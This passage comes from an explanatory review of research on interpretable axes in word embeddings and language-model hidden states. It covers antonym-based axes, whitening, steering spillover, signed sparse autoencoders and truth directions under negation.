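Here Dw is the list of dot products between the word and each axis, and DDᵀ is the table of dot products between the axes. If the axes have length one and are at right angles to each other, DDᵀ is the identity matrix and the word's coordinates equal its projections.

Mathew and colleagues used 1,468 antonym pairs with 300-dimensional vectors from word2vec and GloVe. Because there are far more axes than dimensions, infinitely many sets of coordinates reproduce each word's vector. Choosing the set with the smallest sum of squares splits a meaning among the antonym pairs that express it. If we added a second copy of a to the toy list, for example, the first word would get a coordinate of 0.5 on each copy instead of 1 on one. When many pairs express the same meaning, as is probably true of goodness, each of their axes may therefore rank below an unusual axis that has no near-duplicates.

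Coordinates also become unstable when there are about as many axes as dimensions. Take the nearly parallel axes a = (1, 0) and b = (0.995, 0.1). The word (0, 1) then has the coordinates −9.95 and 10, and a slight change in either axis would change both numbers drastically. A set of roughly 300 axes in 300 dimensions almost always contains some combination this sensitive. Far fewer axes are rarely so close to being linearly dependent, and with far more, the method can avoid extreme coordinates because there are many solutions. Mathew and colleagues called the coordinates near 300 axes meaningless and left that range out of their plots.

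#### Choosing the axes

They tried three ways of choosing a smaller set of axes. One picks axes at random, and another picks those along which the vocabulary varies most. The third starts with the axis of greatest variance and repeatedly adds the one with the lowest average dot product with those already chosen, to make the axes as orthogonal as possible. As printed, the formula keeps the sign of the dot product, so it would select a reversed copy of an earlier axis over one at a right angle, even though the order of words in an antonym pair is arbitrary. Taking absolute values would fix this. The three methods performed similarly except with few axes, where random choice did worse. For most tasks, about 400 axes were enough to match the performance of the original vectors.

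#### What the results establish

Programs that used POLAR's coordinates performed about as well as programs that used the original vectors. With word2vec, accuracy in sorting religious news articles rose from 81.2 to 84.9 per cent, while accuracy on word analogies fell from 74.0 to 70.4 per cent. The full set of 1,468 axes was almost certain to preserve performance because Dᵀe = w recovers the original vector exactly, so every linear classifier on the original vectors has an exact equivalent on the new ones. Random directions would have worked as well, so these scores don't measure whether the axes have the meanings in their names.

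The transformation changes cosines. GloVe's correlation with human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.646 to 0.733 on one standard test, WS353, while word2vec's fell from 0.700 to 0.643. When there are more axes than dimensions, POLAR implicitly shrinks the directions that many long axes lie along. This may have helped GloVe by shrinking a few directions that dominated its cosines.

Human judgements provide better evidence about meaning. For each of 100 words, Mathew and colleagues mixed the five axes on which POLAR gave the word its largest coordinates with five drawn at random from the lower half of the ranking. Three annotators each picked the five that best described the word. The annotators' top choice was among POLAR's five for 87.6 per cent of the words (50 per cent by chance), and their top two both were for 66.7 per cent (22 per cent by chance). All five matched for only 8.6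 per cent, but the annotators agreed with one another on just 2.4 axes on average. The comparison is lenient because the alternatives came from the lower half of POLAR's ranking. It also tests only whether an axis is relevant to the word, not whether the word lies towards the correct pole.

#### Axes for word senses

A static embedding has one vector for "right", so it mixes right–left with right–wrong. Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *SensePOLAR*, extended POLAR to BERT by giving each sense its own pole. They used 1,763 pairs of opposite senses from WordNet that had example sentences there, and averaged BERT's vectors for the word over those sentences. They also subtracted the average word from every result, because BERT's vectors are crowded together. "Snow" and "coal" were then neutral on a black–white axis for ethnicity but clearly apart on the one for colour. They also considered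 ordinary linear projection but found that it did not preserve the original structure of the space, in which the senses were already separate.

In a survey of 15 words, the annotators also chose the method's top-ranked axis 87.6 per cent of the time, and both of its top two axes 55.8 per cent of the time. In another test, annotators saw only a word's scores on ten axes and had to say which of two senses the scores described. They were right for about 95 per cent of the examples, which the researchers had picked by hand. Performance on language tasks mostly held up, though accuracy fell from 63.2 to 59.9 per cent on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another.

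"Doctor" lies strongly towards "guilty" on the innocent–guilty axis. Engler and colleagues suspect this is because there are more stories about guilty doctors than about innocent ones. FrameAxis and BiImp are related methods for static embeddings. BiImp uses opposite concepts instead of single words as its poles.

### Twenty-eight scales in the input table

SemAxis and POLAR treat overlap between axes mainly as something to measure or remove. The overlap could also be a finding if the same scales overlap in people's ratings. Testing this requires ratings of many words on many scales, which Boutyline and Johnston collected by repeating a 1958 semantic differential study. Their 1,750 participants, roughly representative of the United States, rated the original 360 words on the original 20 scales and on newer, more social ones such as free–unfree. An average of 24 people rated each word on each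 scale.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared these ratings with the input tables of three of Google's Gemma 3 models (1, 12 and 27 billion parameters). They used 28 of the scales and the 301 words that are single tokens. They built an axis for each scale by averaging the scaled differences of ten antonym pairs, and measured a word's position by its cosine with that axis. The correlation between positions and ratings was between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale.

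The 28 scales form 378 pairs, and the survey gives a correlation for each. For example, soft–hard and kind–cruel are positively correlated if people who rate a word as soft also tend to rate it as kind. The researchers used three methods to measure how the two scales in each pair are related in the 12-billion-parameter model, and checked how well each method reproduced the survey correlations.

| Measure of how two scales are related in the model | Correlation with the survey |
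|---|---|
| Correlation of projections across the 301 words | 0.82 |
| Correlation of projections across all tokens | 0.73 |
| Cosine between the two axes | 0.76 |

The cosine is the strictest of these measures because it doesn't involve the rated words. Many of the cosines were below 0.05, but a large share lay between 0.1 and 0.3. Those values would seem small as correlations, but they are large in a space with more than 1,000 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of at most about 0.03. Such a space also has room for 28 axes at right angles, so the overlap isn't forced by a lack of dimensions.

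Kozlowski and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the projections of the 301 words. The first three components accounted for between 40 and 55 per cent of the variance, compared with about 11 per cent if the 28 sets of projections had been uncorrelated. In the survey, three components accounted for more of the variance and matched Evaluation, Potency and Activity. The first had "fraud" and "thief" at one end and "peace" at the other. The second separated "lazy" and "soft" from "sword" and "army", and the third separated "chair" and "box" from "tornado" and "puppies".

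In the Gemma models, the first component was also Evaluation, with bad–good as its strongest scale at all three sizes. The third roughly matched Activity, with excited–calm and fast–slow among its strongest scales. The second, which Kozlowski and colleagues call "vibrancy", ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "charming", and its strongest scales were blank–colorful and bland–savory. Potency doesn't appear as a component of its own in the input tables.

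### What whitening removes

Some researchers would remove the overlap between these axes. The reasoning comes from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) and starts from the fact that a model's predictions don't determine the angles between its output vectors. However the space of output vectors is stretched, a matching change to the final hidden states can keep the predictions the same. Something else therefore has to determine which angles are meaningful.

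Park and colleagues proposed the criterion that causally separable concepts should lie at right angles. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. English–French and English–Russian aren't, because a word can't be changed to French and to Russian at once.

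Finding a geometry that satisfies this for every pair of concepts would be impractical, so Park and colleagues added an assumption. If someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary and learns that it is French, this says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, the covariance matrix Σ of the output vectors narrows down the choice of geometry. Some freedom remains, and the researchers admit that they have no principle for settling it. They chose the simplest option, in which the new dot product of two directions is

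⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΣ⁻¹b

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure that multiplies every vector by Σ^(−1/2) and then uses ordinary dot products. The multiplication, called whitening, gives the vocabulary the same spread in every direction. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Park and colleagues found that features such as gender, translation and the relation between a country and its capital had perpendicular directions when they were causally separable.

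An example shows what whitening does to correlated scales. Let the first coordinate hold goodness, with a variance of 4 across the vocabulary, and let the second hold the contrast between warmth and cleverness, with a variance of 1. The kind–cruel axis is (2, 1) and the wise–foolish axis is (2, −1), so both consist largely of goodness. Their cosine is 0.6. The correlation between the words' projections onto two axes a and b is

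r = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

which is 0.88 here. It is higher than the cosine because the words themselves vary most in goodness, the direction that the axes share. Whitening halves the first coordinate, so the axes become (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is now 0, and so is the correlation between projections.

Kozlowski and colleagues predicted that whitening the embeddings would weaken the match with human ratings, because people do treat kindness and wisdom as related. When they tested this, the average correlation between projections and ratings fell by about 20 per cent. They concluded that the overlap between axes reflects meaning rather than noise. In the toy example, the whitened and original positions on the kindness axis would correlate at 0.86, so a decline of about this size is expected if their explanation is right.

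Noise could also explain the lower correlations. Whitening enlarges the directions in which the vocabulary varies least, and some of these may hold little besides noise. Amplifying that noise would lower the correlations even on scales that have nothing to do with goodness. The average can't separate the two effects. A larger loss on scales such as kind–cruel than on scales that people rate as evaluatively neutral would favour Kozlowski and colleagues' interpretation.

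The result also doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' theory, which requires right angles only between concepts that vary freely. Neither part of their argument applies well to evaluative scales. It is hard to think of a word for something kind yet thoroughly bad, and learning that a random word means something kind reveals a good deal about whether it means something good. The 20 per cent loss is evidence against whitening before measuring such scales, but Park and colleagues proposed whitening for a different use.

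*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects more broadly to this work and a sequel on categories. If a space has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening can put all the tokens at right angles to each other. Directions for invented categories of unrelated tokens would then satisfy the predicted relations perfectly. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but random directions in 2,000 dimensions are within a degree or two of a right angle on average. In the essay's tests, categories of random objects and untrained output vectors both produced the same pattern as categories of animals. Words for joy were spread around zero on an axis for sadness, where one might expect negative values. A right angle after whitening is therefore weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately.

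### Thirty-two axes in hidden states

The input table affects every text a model reads, but looking up tokens in it is only the first step of processing. Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the comparison in the middle layers of Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, using all 360 words and 32 scales. They put each word into four short prompts, which asked for things such as a definition or the model's associations. They averaged the hidden states over each prompt's tokens and then over the four prompts, at layer 8 of the small model and layer 40 of the large one. To compute each axis, they put ten pairs of antonyms through the same procedure and averaged the differences within the pairs.

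The projections correlated with human ratings at more than 0.8 on the best scales and more than 0.3 on the worst. They matched the ratings better than projections in the input tables did, although the models, words and scales also differed. The small model's projections matched the ratings slightly better than the large model's. The correlations between projections and the cosines between axes again closely followed the correlations between scales in the survey. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

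Three principal components accounted for over 70 per cent of the variance in the words' projections. Part of that concentration comes from the words, as in the toy example with a cosine of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.88, so Kozlowski and Boutyline also analysed the 32 axes themselves, as vectors with 3,072 entries in the small model and 8,192 in the large one. If the axes were all at right angles and of equal length, three components would account for 9.4 per cent of the variance. The top three components accounted for over 45 per cent in the small model and over 33 per cent in the large one.

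The axes are much more concentrated than orthogonal ones would be, but they don't reduce to three dimensions. More than half of the variance lies outside those three in the large model, and probably in the small one as well. Some of that variance must be noise from the choice of antonyms, and some may be what distinguishes one scale from another. The three dimensions capture a smaller share of the variance in the large model, which could mean that it separates the scales more or that its axes contain more noise. Rebuilding the axes from different antonym pairs would help to tell which, since only the noise would change.

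#### Matching the three dimensions

When compared one at a time, the first component matched its survey counterpart well, and both were Evaluation, but the second and third matched poorly. As a set, the three components closely matched those from the survey in all three dimensions.

These findings are compatible because principal component analysis picks the directions of greatest variance, and it can easily mix two directions with similar variances. Suppose the survey's second and third components are Potency, (1, 0), and Activity, (0, 1). A model's components might instead be (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each has a cosine of only about 0.71 with the nearest survey component, yet the two pairs span the same plane. Canonical correlation analysis allows for this mixing by finding the combination of components in one set that correlates most with some combination in the other, then the next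 best combination uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

The method finds some agreement even between unrelated sets, because it searches for the best combinations. With 32 scales and three components on each side, the first correlation would be roughly 0.4 by chance, but the third would usually be below 0.1. Kozlowski and Boutyline report high values for all three, so the agreement goes beyond a single dimension. This supports the claim that the model and the survey share a three-dimensional space, but it doesn't show that the model has separate directions for Potency and Activity.

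### Spillover from one scale to another

If two axes overlap, pushing a word along one of them also moves it along the other. Adding a vector of length s in the direction of axis a changes the word's projection onto axis b by

s · cos(a, b)

This follows from geometry and holds for any vectors. Whether the model's answers change accordingly has to be tested, since later layers might compute kindness from a direction unrelated to the researcher's axis.

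Kozlowski and colleagues tested this in the input table. They asked the model whether it associated a word such as "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel", and computed the probability of each answer. They repeated the question with ten pairs of antonyms for each scale, giving each pair in both orders. Then they moved the vector for "winter" along a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly, by 35 per cent of its length, rescaled it to its original length and asked again. The resulting change on the kind–cruel scale is the spillover. In all the models, spillover was larger between axes with a higher cosine. It reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes in the smallest Gemma model, and was smaller but still substantial in the two larger ones.

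In the study of hidden states, Kozlowski and Boutyline added the axis vector in a middle layer, scaled to 33 per cent of the length of the word's hidden state, and only at the tokens of the word being rated. The word appeared twice in the prompt, both times before the answer, so the steering could affect the answer only through later layers' use of the word's hidden states, not by directly changing the hidden state that predicts the answer. This rules out the trivial success possible when a researcher adds output vectors to the final hidden state.

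The cosines between axes again predicted the direction and size of the spillover. If two axes have a cosine of 0.3, pushing a word along the first by a third of its hidden state's length also moves it along the second by a tenth of that length. The results support the claim that the model uses something close to these axes when it rates words.

Spillover was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but steering also had about a tenth of the effect on the intended scale. If both effects shrink by the same factor, spillover is just as large relative to the intended change, so the smaller spillover doesn't mean the model's scales are more independent. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model is hard to steer.

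Two other factors could also explain some of the tenfold difference between the two Llama models. By the middle of a deep network, later tokens may already have copied information from the word, as Pythia's did from phrases and names, so changing the word at that point would be too late to affect them. The effects are also measured in percentage points, so their size depends on the starting probability. In log-odds, a push that raises a probability from 50 to 73 per cent is the same size as one that raises it from 98 to about 99 per cent. Many spillovers in the smaller Qwen3 model seemed close to zero until the researchers measured them in log-odds. Comparing the two Llama models in log-odds at several layers would show how much of the difference is due to resistance to steering.

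### Could it all be good and bad?

Most of the scales in these studies have a more pleasant end. If the seed words for kindness, beauty and wisdom all contrast something good with something bad, each axis points partly in the same good–bad direction, and the axes would overlap for that reason alone. The survey ratings would overlap in the same way, because people rate kind, beautiful and wise things as good. This shared direction would also explain the spillover. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" would push it towards "good" in general, and the model may then call a piano soft instead of hard because "soft" is the nicer word.

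Cosines between a model's axes can correlate highly with survey correlations even if the axes share nothing except goodness. Suppose that four scales have loadings on goodness of 0.9 for good–bad, 0.8 for kind–cruel, 0.3 for strong–weak and 0.1 for fast–slow. The correlation that goodness alone would produce between two scales is the product of their loadings. In the invented survey below, strong–weak and fast–slow also share something else, which raises their correlation from 0.03 to 0.28. The model's axes share only goodness, and each cosine is a third of the corresponding product.

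| Pair of scales | Correlation in the survey | Cosine in the model |
|---|---|---|
| good–bad and kind–cruel | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| good–bad and strong–weak | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| good–bad and fast–slow | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| kind–cruel and strong–weak | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| kind–cruel and fast–slow | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| strong–weak and fast–slow | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The two columns correlate at 0.92, although the model lacks the one relation unrelated to goodness. The 0.76 in the Gemma input table could have arisen in a similar way.

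Other results are harder to explain by goodness alone. Gemma's third component resembled Activity, and its second, though its name is uncertain, did not simply repeat Evaluation. In the Llama models, all three canonical correlations were high, whereas with only one shared dimension the second and third would be near their chance levels. Most likely, goodness accounts for much of the agreement and other dimensions account for a smaller part. Nobody has measured how large each part is, because neither paper removed goodness from the axes and repeated the comparison.

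Such a control would be straightforward. A researcher would build a good–bad direction g, scaled to length one, from seed words that don't appear in any other axis, and subtract its component from each axis a:

a′ = a − (a · g)g

The researcher would also have to remove good–bad from the human data, by replacing the ordinary correlations between scales with partial correlations that control for each word's good–bad rating. If the cosines between the remaining axes still predicted the partial correlations, the similarity between the model's axes and human ratings would extend beyond Evaluation. In the invented example, the partial correlation between strong–weak and fast–slow is 0.27. The partial correlations of kind–cruel with those two scales are 0.07 and 0.02, not exactly 0, because the good–bad ratings measure goodness imperfectly. If g fully captures the model's goodness direction, the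 remaining cosine between strong–weak and fast–slow is 0, so the control would reveal that the model lacks the relation found in the human ratings. To test spillover, the researcher would steer along a′ and check whether the effects still follow the remaining cosines.

The subtraction has to be thorough. If g has a cosine of 0.8 with the model's true good–bad direction, 36 per cent of the overlap due to goodness survives in the same pattern as before, and the axes could still agree with the survey because of goodness. The researcher can check that projections onto the new axes no longer correlate with ratings of goodness beyond what the partial correlations allow. Removing a random direction instead of g would show how much the comparison changes for reasons unrelated to goodness.

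This control can't show where the shared goodness comes from. It may be part of how the model represents kindness or softness, or it may come from the particular words on the seed lists. To find out, a researcher could balance the lists, as with word frequency. A soft–hard axis might use equal numbers of pairs where the hard word is better, such as mushy–firm, and pairs where it is worse, such as gentle–harsh. If the balanced axis still correlates with good–bad, the correlation comes from the model's representation of softness. This doesn't work for scales like kind–cruel, because nearly every word for cruelty also describes something bad.

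## One two-sided axis or two separate features

Subtracting one pole from the other gives a line whether or not the poles lie in opposite directions. Suppose neutral words are at (0, 0), "good" is at (1, 1) and "bad" is at (−1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the axis runs along the first coordinate, with "good" at 1, "bad" at −1 and neutral words at 0. These projections look like a two-sided scale, but the cosine between the poles, measured from neutral, is 0. Both poles also lie 1 unit up the second coordinate, which the subtraction cancels. The projections would be the same if "good" were at (1, 0) and "bad" at (−1, 0), so they can't show whether the poles are opposite. The finding that two poles match human ratings better than one can't show this either.

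### Measuring from a neutral point

Let u be the displacement from the neutral point to one pole and v the displacement to the other. They can always be written as

u = s + a and v = s − a

where a is half the difference between the poles and s is the part that both displacements share. The usual axis depends only on a. If u and v are equally long, their cosine is

cos(u, v) = (‖s‖² − ‖a‖²) / (‖s‖² + ‖a‖²)

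| Length of s relative to a | Cosine between the displacements |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |

The position of neutral words also matters, both along the axis and away from it. If they sit at one pole, as they might on a royal–non-royal axis, that pole is only the absence of a feature. The displacement from neutral words to that pole is then close to zero, and its direction is mostly noise. Neutral words can also project to the exact middle of the axis but lie far from the line between the poles. In the example, they are 1 unit from that line, which is half the distance between "good" and "bad".

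The shared part s may represent intensity, so that "wonderful" and "terrible" both have a lot of it and "average" has little. To check, a researcher can use human ratings y that run from −1 to 1 with 0 as neutral, and fit each word's vector w as

w ≈ n + y a + |y| s

where n is the neutral point. If s is intensity, the projections of new words onto it should rise towards both ends of the scale. But very good and very bad words may also be rarer than "average", so the researcher has to control for frequency. And a single scale can produce a shared part without any separate features, if it bends through many dimensions as in Karkada and colleagues' theory. Ambivalent texts might help here. If goodness and badness are separate features that add up, a bittersweet story should lie at about n + 2s, far from neutral. On one signed scale, its good and bad parts would cancel.

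Choosing the neutral point badly can make antipodal poles look like separate features. Suppose the poles really are antipodal, each at distance 1 from the true neutral point, and every neutral word also has some meaning of its own, of length 1, in a direction unrelated to the axis. If the researcher measures from the average of k such words, the cosine will be about

(1 − k) / (1 + k)

This is 0 for a single word such as "table", −0.82 for ten words and −0.98 for a hundred. Averaging doesn't remove what the neutral words share, so nouns make a poor neutral point for adjectives. Words like "average", "ordinary" and "mediocre" would be better. The researcher can also split the neutral words into two halves and measure each pole from a different half, so that the same error doesn't enter both displacements.

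Work on emotions provides partial evidence of this kind. In Sun and colleagues' study, steering towards either end of valence raised arousal, as would be expected if both ends shared an intensity component. In Sofroniew and colleagues' study, denying an emotion brought its vector to near zero without reversing it. Both results count against the idea that each emotion is simply the negative of another, but neither study measured the cosine between the directions from a well-chosen neutral point to good and to bad.

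### Why ordinary sparse autoencoders split a signed concept

Sparse autoencoders don't need seed words, so they offer another way to look for two-sided concepts. An encoder turns a hidden state x into activations z, one for each latent, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i, b is a fixed vector, and training keeps most of the activations at zero. Researchers have found latents for things as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge or text in Hebrew script.

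In most sparse autoencoders, latent activations can't be negative. Suppose a model stores sentiment along a direction d, with a value of 2 for praise, −2 for criticism and 0 for everything else. A latent with direction d can reconstruct praise with an activation of 2, but criticism would require −2, so the autoencoder needs a second latent with direction −d. One latent would be enough if the decoder bias b were shifted to −2d. Criticism would then have an activation of 0, neutral text 2 and praise 4. But the latent would be active on nearly all text, which training for sparsity discourages.

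Two latents are the better choice if the poles are separate features. Suppose "good" is at (1, 1) and "bad" is at (−1, 1). With one latent for each pole, an autoencoder can reconstruct any text using a single active latent. With a signed latent along (1, 0), it would also need a second active latent along (0, 1). In principle, then, an autoencoder that allows negative activations could reveal which arrangement a model uses.

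Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, built one. They showed that three common types of sparse autoencoder each perform one step of a standard method for finding sparse codes, with an added condition that forbids negative activations. They dropped the condition. One of the three types, TopK, keeps the k latents with the highest raw scores. AbsTopK keeps those with the largest absolute scores, along with their signs:

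zᵢ = uᵢ if |uᵢ| is among the k largest absolute values, and 0 otherwise

where uᵢ is the encoder's raw score for latent i. With k = 2, the two rules treat the following scores differently.

| Latent | Raw score | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in using "man" or "woman", and showed a latent that was positive on "man" and negative on "woman". This is a single example, and like any axis built by subtraction, it doesn't show whether zero is neutral. Testing a sentence with "person" in the same place would help to show that.

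They trained AbsTopK, TopK and a third type, JumpReLU, on four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK rebuilt the hidden states more accurately at most levels of sparsity. They describe seven probing and steering tasks, but their full results table lists only six, each at two layers of each model. AbsTopK was best in 40 of those 48 comparisons and tied in one.

AbsTopK won all 16 comparisons on two of the tasks and 24 of 32 on the others. One of the two measures how well removing the latents for gender repairs a classifier that confuses profession with gender. The other measures whether removing the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) avoided both tasks in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* because a 2026 audit had raised doubts about their reliability.

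Zhu and colleagues also steered Qwen3-4B and Gemma2-2B towards safer answers, and compared AbsTopK with difference-in-means, which takes the difference between the averages of two labelled sets of examples. Both methods raised safety scores on HarmBench by more than 50 points, with difference-in-means slightly ahead in three of four settings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that checks whether steering has damaged the model's general abilities, AbsTopK was slightly ahead in three settings and tied in the fourth. No gap between the two methods was larger than 1 point. The result is impressive for a method that finds its directions without labels, but it is weak evidence about two-sided concepts because safety steering pushes in only one direction.

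Better reconstruction isn't evidence of opposite meanings either. A signed latent can be positive or negative, so a dictionary of 10,000 signed latents offers 20,000 directions. The extra directions could improve reconstruction even if the two ends of each latent represent unrelated features.

### What the two sides of a latent mean

Wieciech and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services, tested this possibility directly. Their Sign-Aware Gated autoencoder separates the decision whether a latent is active from the calculation of how active it is. It first measures how far the hidden state lies along the latent's direction:

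t = d · (x − b)

Leaving out a small trained offset, the activation is

- g⁺t if αt + β is above δ⁺
- g⁻t if αt + β is below −δ⁻
- 0 otherwise

The model learns all of these constants. The thresholds δ⁺ and δ⁻ mark the edges of a dead zone in which the latent stays off. If both thresholds are 1.5, α and both gains are 1, and β is 0, then t = 1 gives 0, t = 2 gives 2 and t = −2 gives −2. An older method would subtract the threshold and return 0.5 for t = 2, which makes active latents systematically too weak.

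Wieciech and colleagues used artificial data to confirm that ordinary latents have to come in pairs to represent two-sided axes. They generated data from 128 signed axes and compared the reconstructed value on each axis with the true one. If the reconstruction is accurate, the slope should be 1 on both sides. An ordinary gated autoencoder with 128 latents had average slopes of 0.59 on the positive side and −0.05 on the negative side, so it recovered almost none of the negative side. With 256 latents, the slopes were 1.02 and 1.04. The sign-aware version reached 1.04 and 1.06 with only 128.

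They then trained autoencoders on three kinds of vector from the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B: the attention output, the output of the feed-forward network (the other main part of a layer), and the main stream of hidden states. With about 64 latents active at a time, a sign-aware autoencoder with 16,384 latents reconstructed the vectors nearly as well as an ordinary gated one with 32,768, and sometimes better. It also had far fewer latents that never fired.

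The share of latents that fired on both sides ranged from 0.039, in the main stream of SmolLM3-3B, to 0.767, in that model's feed-forward output. For AbsTopK, the share was essentially 1 at four of the six sites. If firing on both sides meant having two opposite meanings, nearly everything AbsTopK finds at those sites would have an opposite, presumably including things with no obvious opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

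#### The blinded audit

To find out what the two sides mean, the researchers sampled 150 two-sided latents, 25 from each site. For each side, they collected 12 passages in which the latent fired, eight of the strongest and four at random. They removed anything that would identify the side or the strength of the activation. Two language models then described the sides and classified their relation as opposite, same domain but not opposite, unrelated, or unclear.

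| Items | Sides judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Sign-aware latents | 64% |
| AbsTopK latents | 59% |
| Nearly opposite pairs of ordinary latents | 63% |
| Sides taken at random from different latents | 65% |

The judges agreed that the two sides were opposites for only 2 of 135 sign-aware latents (1.5 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 4.7). The rate for random pairs was 0. Opposites were rare for every method tested, including the ordinary autoencoders that use separate latents. One of the exceptions separated concrete, countable things from abstract plural nouns, a real contrast that a researcher would probably not have thought to look for.

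The judges agreed only moderately (0.50 after correcting for chance). When the researchers split the passages for one side into two sets, the judges recognised the sets as related only 75 per cent of the time. But both judges correctly labelled all four clear examples of opposites that the researchers included as a check. A bigger problem is that both sides were at least partly interpretable for only 36 per cent of the latents. Even among those, two pairs of opposites would make up only about 4 per cent.

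#### Why the latents still work in both directions

The same latents did move the model's output in both directions. Wieciech and colleagues varied one latent's activation at a time, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. Their score is the negative of the correlation between the changes at the two extremes. It is 1 if every token that becomes more likely at the positive extreme becomes less likely at the negative one.

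Sign-aware latents scored 0.83 on average, and AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way mostly damaged the output in similar ways. Pairs of ordinary latents with nearly opposite directions did no better, at −0.38 to −0.71. Equal pushes along exactly opposite directions would be the same as pushing a single latent both ways, so the pairs were probably not close enough to opposite to act as one axis.

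These results are compatible with the audit because reversing a push tends to reverse its effect, whatever the direction means. Suppose a positive push changes the log-probabilities by L + E and a negative one by −L + E, where L is the part that reverses and E is the damage common to both. If L and E are uncorrelated, the score is

(‖L‖² − ‖E‖²) / (‖L‖² + ‖E‖²)

A score of 0.83 means that the part of the effect common to both pushes is about 0.3 times as large as the part that reverses, and a score of −0.4 means that it is about 1.5 times as large. The score measures how much the model's response reverses when the push does. Even a high score doesn't show that the tokens which gain from a positive push mean the opposite of those which gain from a negative one.

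One latent in Pythia's attention output was positive on "Parent Revolution", the name of an American education group, and negative on names of media owned by Rupert Murdoch. Pushing the latent in either direction could make one set of names more likely and the other less likely, although the two are not opposite in meaning. Wieciech and colleagues attribute such pairs to the autoencoder's training objective, which favors putting two features on one latent if they are strongly anticorrelated in the data. Such features only occasionally have opposite meanings. It may also be useful for the model itself to place unrelated features in opposite directions. If they seldom occur in the same text, sharing an axis saves space and causes little interference.

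A cosine near −1 between two features doesn't establish that their meanings are opposed. Researchers know from the words "good" and "bad" that the meanings are opposites, so they need the cosine only to measure how the model arranges them. For latents found by an autoencoder, they have to check the meanings separately.

The audit also can't show how a model represents good and bad, because it searched a sample of latents for contrasts rather than looking for the representation of a known contrast. The autoencoder might also miss a two-sided scale even if the model has one. In another test on artificial data, when two or more pairs of opposites were active in the same example, fewer than 5 per cent of pairs ended up on a single latent of their own. Real hidden states probably contain many features at once.

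Both models are small, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the researchers examined only one middle layer of each. The intervention scores were lower in the larger model (0.52 to 0.80) than in the smaller one (0.92 to 0.97), but the models also differ in many ways other than size. A much larger model has more dimensions, so it doesn't have to store unrelated features on one line as often, but it also has more features to store. This makes it hard to guess what an audit of one would find.

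### Truth and the word "not"

The best evidence that one apparent axis was really two comes from research on truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier that could tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on statements containing "not", even though it had been trained on many topics. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained this failure.

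They collected true and false statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and added a negated version of each. They took the hidden state at the last token, mostly from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, and modelled it as

x ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements but from true to false in negated ones.

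If t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 1) and the topic average is at zero, the four kinds of statement lie at the corners of a square. An axis built only from affirmative statements runs along one of its diagonals.

| Statement | True? | Position | Projection onto the affirmative axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India. | yes | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Bhopal is in France. | no | (−1, −1) | −1.41 |
| Bhopal is not in France. | yes | (1, −1) | 0 |
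| Bhopal is not in India. | no | (−1, 1) | 0 |

The axis perfectly separates true from false affirmative statements but does not separate negated ones. If t_P were longer than t_G, the true negated statement would score below the false one. Tests on affirmative statements could not reveal this problem, however many topics they covered, because the contributions of t_G and t_P always change together in such statements.

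The product τp is 1 when the statement would be true without the word "not", and −1 when it would be false. "Bhopal is not in India" has a product of 1 because Bhopal is in India. The direction t_P may therefore reflect whether the claim is true without "not", or perhaps just whether "Bhopal" and "India" are associated, while t_G reflects the truth of the whole sentence.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares and tested them on topics they had left out. Projections onto t_G separated true from false statements almost perfectly, whether affirmative or negated. Projections onto t_P did the same for affirmative statements, but almost exactly reversed the order of true and false for negated ones. Principal component analysis found the same two directions. After the researchers removed the differences between topics and averaged over statements, the first two components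 accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variance, and their cosine similarities with t_G and t_P were 0.98 and 0.97. In the raw hidden states, they accounted for only about 10 per cent. Statements joined by "and" or "or", and statements in German, did not add a third large component. Two main dimensions also appeared in models from the Gemma, LLaMA2 and Mistral families.

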